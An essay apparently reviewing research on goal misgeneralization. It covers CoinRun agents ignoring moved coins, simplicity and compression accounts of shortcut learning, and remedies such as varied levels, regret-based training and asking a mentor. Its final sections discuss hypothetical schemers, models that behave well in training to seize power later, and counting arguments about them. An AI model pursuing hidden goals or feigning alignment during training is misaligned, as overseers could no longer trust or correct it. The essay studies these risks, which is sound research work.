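In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is at the right end of every level, next to a wall, and touching it ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

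Counting collected coins overstates what such an agent has learned, because any agent that runs right will touch some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels. Their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a rule that moved right and jumped at random. They think the small difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and jumped against it until time ran out, with the coin in plain view behind it.

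Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. When that share was 2%, the agents missed the coin far less often, and increasing it reduced the misses further.

The agents' actor and critic networks had learned different shortcuts. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The wall did not affect the actor's choices in the same way. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, even though its critic gave the highest values to positions there. This makes sense if each network learned a simple function for its own task. The actor can press right all the time without using any information from the screen, but the critic's values have to rise as the agent gets closer to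 the coin, so it needs a visual cue, and a tall wall is easy to detect.

Simplicity is only one of the explanations Langosco and colleagues offer, and they did not measure it. A substitute goal may also be easier to learn because pursuing it brings reward more often. In another game, agents collected keys and earned a reward for each chest they opened. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so keys were always useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could not use.

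### How many counterexamples does it take?

Marty and colleagues' compression theory explains why a few levels can matter so much. A learner that minimises total description length keeps a shortcut until the cost of its errors exceeds the extra length of the better rule. The switch comes at

N* = extra bits / excess cost per example

In the earlier example, with one coin in fifty moved, the shortcut saved 50 bits but added 0.1 bits per level, so the preference switched to the longer rule at 500 levels. If only one level in 500 has its coin elsewhere, the shortcut adds 0.01 bits per level and the switch comes at 5,000 levels. If the coin never moves, the shortcut adds nothing, and no amount of data will favour the longer rule. Langosco's first agents were trained on levels like these, so another 100,000 would not have helped.

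Under the same theory, a preference for simplicity can also prevent mistakes. Suppose that some training levels contain hidden traps, and that certain background tiles reveal them, but only in the themes used for training. A policy that memorises the tiles takes 200 more bits to describe than "move towards the coin" and saves a further 0.02 bits per level, so the learner switches to it after 10,000 levels. The learner runs to the right for the first 500 levels, follows the coin rule, which works everywhere, until 10,000, and then relies on tiles that don't reveal traps in a new theme.

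Marty and colleagues tested both thresholds with images based on Colored MNIST, a standard set of tinted handwritten digits. A network had to classify each digit as below or above 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, and its colour was an easier but less reliable cue. A watermark in the last column of pixels could be more reliable than the shape, but using it required memorising a set of random patterns specific to each environment.

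To estimate the description length of each cue, the researchers trained networks on pictures in which only that cue was informative, and added up the extra bits needed to encode new examples before the networks had finished learning. A cue is simple by this measure if a network learns it quickly. They then trained networks on the full pictures and found the amount of data at which the networks began to rely more on a different cue. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Making the colour less reliable caused an earlier switch to shape, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch away from shape.

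That is a strong result for such a simple theory, but the description lengths came from the same kind of network whose behaviour they were meant to predict. The experiment shows that the speed at which networks learn each cue separately predicts which one they will use when they have a choice, but not that a measure of simplicity defined independently of the network would predict this equally well. The networks also moved gradually from one cue to another, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

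### From labelled pictures to agents

These results come from supervised learning, where a network that gets a picture wrong immediately receives the right answer. An agent that runs past a coin gets a reward of zero, the same as for falling into lava, and has to discover the better route itself. This is fairly easy in CoinRun, since even an agent that ignores the coin touches it about half the time. Where agents rarely reach the reward by accident, they will probably need many more counterexamples than the formula suggests. If two policies earn the same reward in every training level, the supervised result applies unchanged, because a reward-based learner has no reason to switch between them.

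*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* derives a version of the threshold for reinforcement learning:

n* / ln n* = complexity gap / regret gap

Here n is the number of episodes, the regret gap is how much more return the better policy earns, and the complexity gap is the difference between the two policies' local learning coefficients, the paper's measure of complexity. With a complexity gap of 10 and a regret gap of 0.02, the learner starts to favour the better policy after about 4,200 episodes. Halving the regret gap raises this to about 9,100. The proof covers an idealised Bayesian learner, mainly in environments with deterministic transitions, and nobody has worked out exactly how that learner relates to ordinary gradient descent.

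The paper's grid experiment, described earlier, supports the general picture. The agent was a mouse whose goal was to reach some cheese. The cheese was in a random position in 60% of episodes, but the mouse still went through a phase of heading for the top-left corner. Over 25 runs, the estimated complexity averaged 126 in this phase and 329 once the mouse went for the cheese. If training had stopped during the corner phase, the agent would have seemed to have the wrong goal. This phase did not appear in some settings with a higher discount factor, so training doesn't always pass through simpler policies first.

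*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) measured how common counterexamples need to be in three maze games, using ordinary training on randomly drawn levels. When the cheese was usually in one corner, agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Agents in a version of the keys-and-chests game also needed about 10% counterexamples. In a game where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Training for much longer made agents only slightly more robust in the dish game. The compression theory predicts that more data will help, so this small improvement supports it only weakly.

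Agents also learn shortcuts in games that nobody altered to induce them, as the Sonic agents did when they timed their jumps by the clock. In the Atari game Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that infer the ball's position from that paddle. Maps of important pixels had also highlighted the ball, so the agents seemed to be playing properly. But their scores fell when the opponent stood still after returning the ball, a change that should not affect a player who watches the ball.

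Blüml and colleagues made similar changes to many other games, mostly ones that should make the game easier, such as stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross. On 15 games, about 130 people practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. Average human scores rose on 13 of the games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10. The comparison is uneven because people already know about balls and roads, but it shows that the agents had learned something other than the obvious rules. Whether they had learned something simpler is less clear. A paddle and a ball are both moving rectangles, and the paddle may just be larger and easier for a network to detect.

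### Finding the levels that matter

The most direct remedy is to vary the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained CoinRun agents with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agents then collected coins wherever they were placed. Langosco and colleagues had less success with a maze in which the cheese appeared somewhere in a region around one corner. Their agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

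In both cases, the researchers already knew which feature to vary. Designers usually don't, and a general preference for smoother functions won't identify it. For example, networks trained with a penalty on effective degree still relied on the easier digits in the joined pictures of digits and vehicles. Data augmentation doesn't solve the problem either, because shifting or tinting a picture doesn't move the coin relative to the wall. Augmentation that imposes a false invariance could also teach the agent to ignore the coin.

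Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding informative levels automatically by searching for those with high regret. They first prove that ordinary training can fail. Suppose the levels that separate the two goals make up a share α of training, and that training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no more than ε, one such policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly. With α and ε both at 0.02, an agent could score zero on every level where the coin has moved and still be within the tolerance. Whether training actually produces such a policy depends on the inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't cover.

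The alternative is to minimise the largest regret over all levels. If an agent ignores the coin, an adversary that chooses levels with high regret will choose ones with a moved coin, and the agent will train on them until it stops ignoring the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective loses at most ε on any mixture of the levels. The result assumes the agent can see which level it is in. Choosing the levels with the lowest return would be less useful, because many of those may be impossible. An impossible level has no regret, since even the best policy fails there.

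This remedy shows the agent more levels where the shortcut fails. In the compression formula, this increases the shortcut's excess loss but doesn't change the preference for short rules.

Practical methods approximate the adversary by storing high-regret levels, which they replay and sometimes edit. In the corner game, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of the underlying levels had the cheese outside the corner, while ordinary training needed 10%. The best method, ACCEL with the exact maximum return for each level, learned it at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When no underlying levels had the cheese outside the corner, it succeeded only if its edits could create such levels.

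The exact maximum return is rarely available outside a small maze. The practical alternative is the best return that any attempt at the level has achieved so far, but with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. The informative levels had few chests, so agents seldom did well on them by chance, and these levels wrongly appeared to have little to gain. Every version of the method also relies on the reward being correct in unusual levels, which a designer is least likely to have thought about.

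### Keeping more than one goal in play

An agent could instead detect that its training data fit more than one goal. Armstrong and colleagues built a CoinRun agent that does this with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and compared what it saw with its earlier experience. It then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for touching the coin. A cautious version pursued the average of the two. Another version showed a person a typical high-scoring picture for each candidate so that the person could choose the right one.

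| Agent | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Two candidate rewards, averaged | 65.4% |
| Two candidate rewards, one chosen by a person | 71.7% |

One bit of human feedback helped a lot here because the algorithm had already narrowed the possible rewards to two. But the last agent also trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the reward the person chose, and the ordinary agent didn't get this extra training. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent does when it trains on these levels with the true reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem remains. A company also keeps the algorithm secret, which makes the result hard to check or build on.

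*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from image recognition networks that adjust to unlabelled new pictures by becoming more confident. Five runs of one method ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 33% to 45%. Adjusting several copies at once, pushing them to rely on different features, and combining their answers raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points in various tests. These gains are modest, and combining answers is harder for an agent, which can't run right and turn back for the coin at the same time.

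### Asking for help

An agent could also ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert, which had trained with moved coins, to choose an action for it. With one set of methods, the agent asked when it was unusually unsure which action to take. This raised the number of coins collected, but the agent made most of its requests after it had reached the right-hand wall and found nothing there. Asking at random moments worked better, probably because more of the help arrived before the agent had passed the coin.

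Detecting unusual observations worked better than the methods based on uncertainty, but even the best detector only matched asking at random. To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems to decide when to ask, this time directly on the levels with moved coins, which a real designer could not do. The system that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system that saw only the original agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% of the time when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where there was often a coin.

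Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent cannot detect that the coin is in the wrong place. This is a serious drawback of a representation that keeps only the information needed to earn reward, because the discarded detail may be the one that would have indicated that the agent needed help. An anomaly detector that works on raw images avoids this problem in principle, but in these tests it did barely better than the uncertainty methods, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

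### Does simplicity predict the goals of advanced AI?

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to develop unintended goals for similar reasons. Their arguments use different measures of simplicity, and the conclusions depend heavily on which measure describes real training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is about "mesa-optimisers", trained models that search for ways to achieve some objective. One of its arguments assumes that training favours models with short descriptions, and that a general search procedure is a shorter way to produce good behaviour than a long list of specific responses. If so, training would tend to produce models that search, and their objective need not be the one the designers intended.

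This argument holds only if simplicity is measured by description length alone, ignoring running time. Hubinger and colleagues expect the opposite result if training penalises running time, because the penalty favours policies with good responses worked out in advance. Networks do a limited amount of computation for each output, so they may be unable to run a search that is short to describe but slow, like the perfect chess program. This weakens the argument, although a language model that reasons at length before answering has much more time to search. The coin experiment doesn't settle whether the argument is right, because an agent can run right without searching for anything.

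A second argument concerns schemers, models that behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. Many different long-term goals could motivate this, so a learner biased toward simple goals might find one that is simpler than the goal its designers intended. A goal is simple in this sense if its description is short, given everything else the model has already learned. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, finds this argument fairly unpersuasive, partly because the simplicity benefits seem to him "quite small".

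A small difference in description length can have a large effect. If training gave each goal a probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the goal's description length in bits, a goal 5 bits shorter than another would be 32 times as likely. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether gradient descent is sensitive to such small differences in a model with billions of parameters, and there is little evidence either way.

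Carlsmith thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on a counting argument. In the general form given in the post *counting arguments in ai safety*, an X is much more likely than a Y if there are many more Xs than Ys and no strong reason to expect a Y. For schemers, the premises are that far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, and that training doesn't strongly favour the honest ones. If every goal counts equally, the argument uses no measure of simplicity.

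Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually do reasonably well on new data. Belrose and Pope also see no good reason to treat all goals as equally likely, and they doubt that an AI system has an inner goal separate from its behaviour. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the argument to the creationist claim that evolution could not have found working proteins because hardly any possible proteins work. Evolution doesn't pick proteins at random, just as training doesn't pick goals at random.

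One reply is that overfitting was a real problem until researchers found ways to avoid it, so its rarity today doesn't show that the original worry was unreasonable. On this view, researchers haven't yet found equivalent methods for avoiding scheming. That seems a fair defence of worrying about scheming, but it doesn't justify giving every function equal weight. Networks favour some functions over others, often simpler ones, and a count that ignores this will give the wrong answer.

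Weighting the count of goals by simplicity doesn't settle whether scheming or honesty is more likely. Suppose that 1,000 goals lead to scheming and one leads to honesty, and each goal has weight 2^(−L), where L is its description length in bits. If each scheming goal takes 10 bits more to describe than the honest one, scheming and honesty are about equally likely. If each takes 20 bits more, honesty is about 1,000 times as likely. If each is as short as the honest goal, scheming is 1,000 times as likely. The number of goals matters much less than their lengths, which neither side can currently measure.

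In the coin experiment, moving the coin in a small share of levels was enough to correct the agent's goal, because the wrong goal earned less reward in those levels. But a successful schemer behaves well throughout training, so it earns as much reward on each example as a model with the intended goal, and more examples of the same kind would never rule it out. Training could still work against scheming if scheming made the model slower or led to occasional mistakes, or if training settled the model's goals before the model was able to scheme.

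*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* makes a newer argument of this type about agents that seek resources or control. Suppose an agent trains in many different environments, and that the best policy would recognise each one and respond with a plan made for it. If gaining resources is useful in most of them, a single routine for doing so may be simpler than all those separate plans. By the paper's measure, the idealised learner can prefer this routine even though it earns less, as long as

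complexity gap > (n / ln n) × regret gap

An advantage of this version is that we can use it to predict when it should stop applying, because the right-hand side grows with training whenever the tailored policy gets more reward. The paper does not test this version, and the mouse in its example had no resources to gather.

The local learning coefficient in that formula is close to an idea in an earlier forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*. The post suggests that a goal is simple if it fixes few of the network's parameters. In a space with three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves a line, and a search is more likely to hit the surface. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the size of the target. For example, a network could learn a goal early because its reward is frequent, then keep it even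 though another goal would fix fewer parameters. The post proposes training several hundred copies of a network to see which solutions leave the most parameters free. Researchers can do this for a mouse, because they can identify its goal by moving the cheese. To do it for scheming, they would first need a reliable way to tell which models were schemers.
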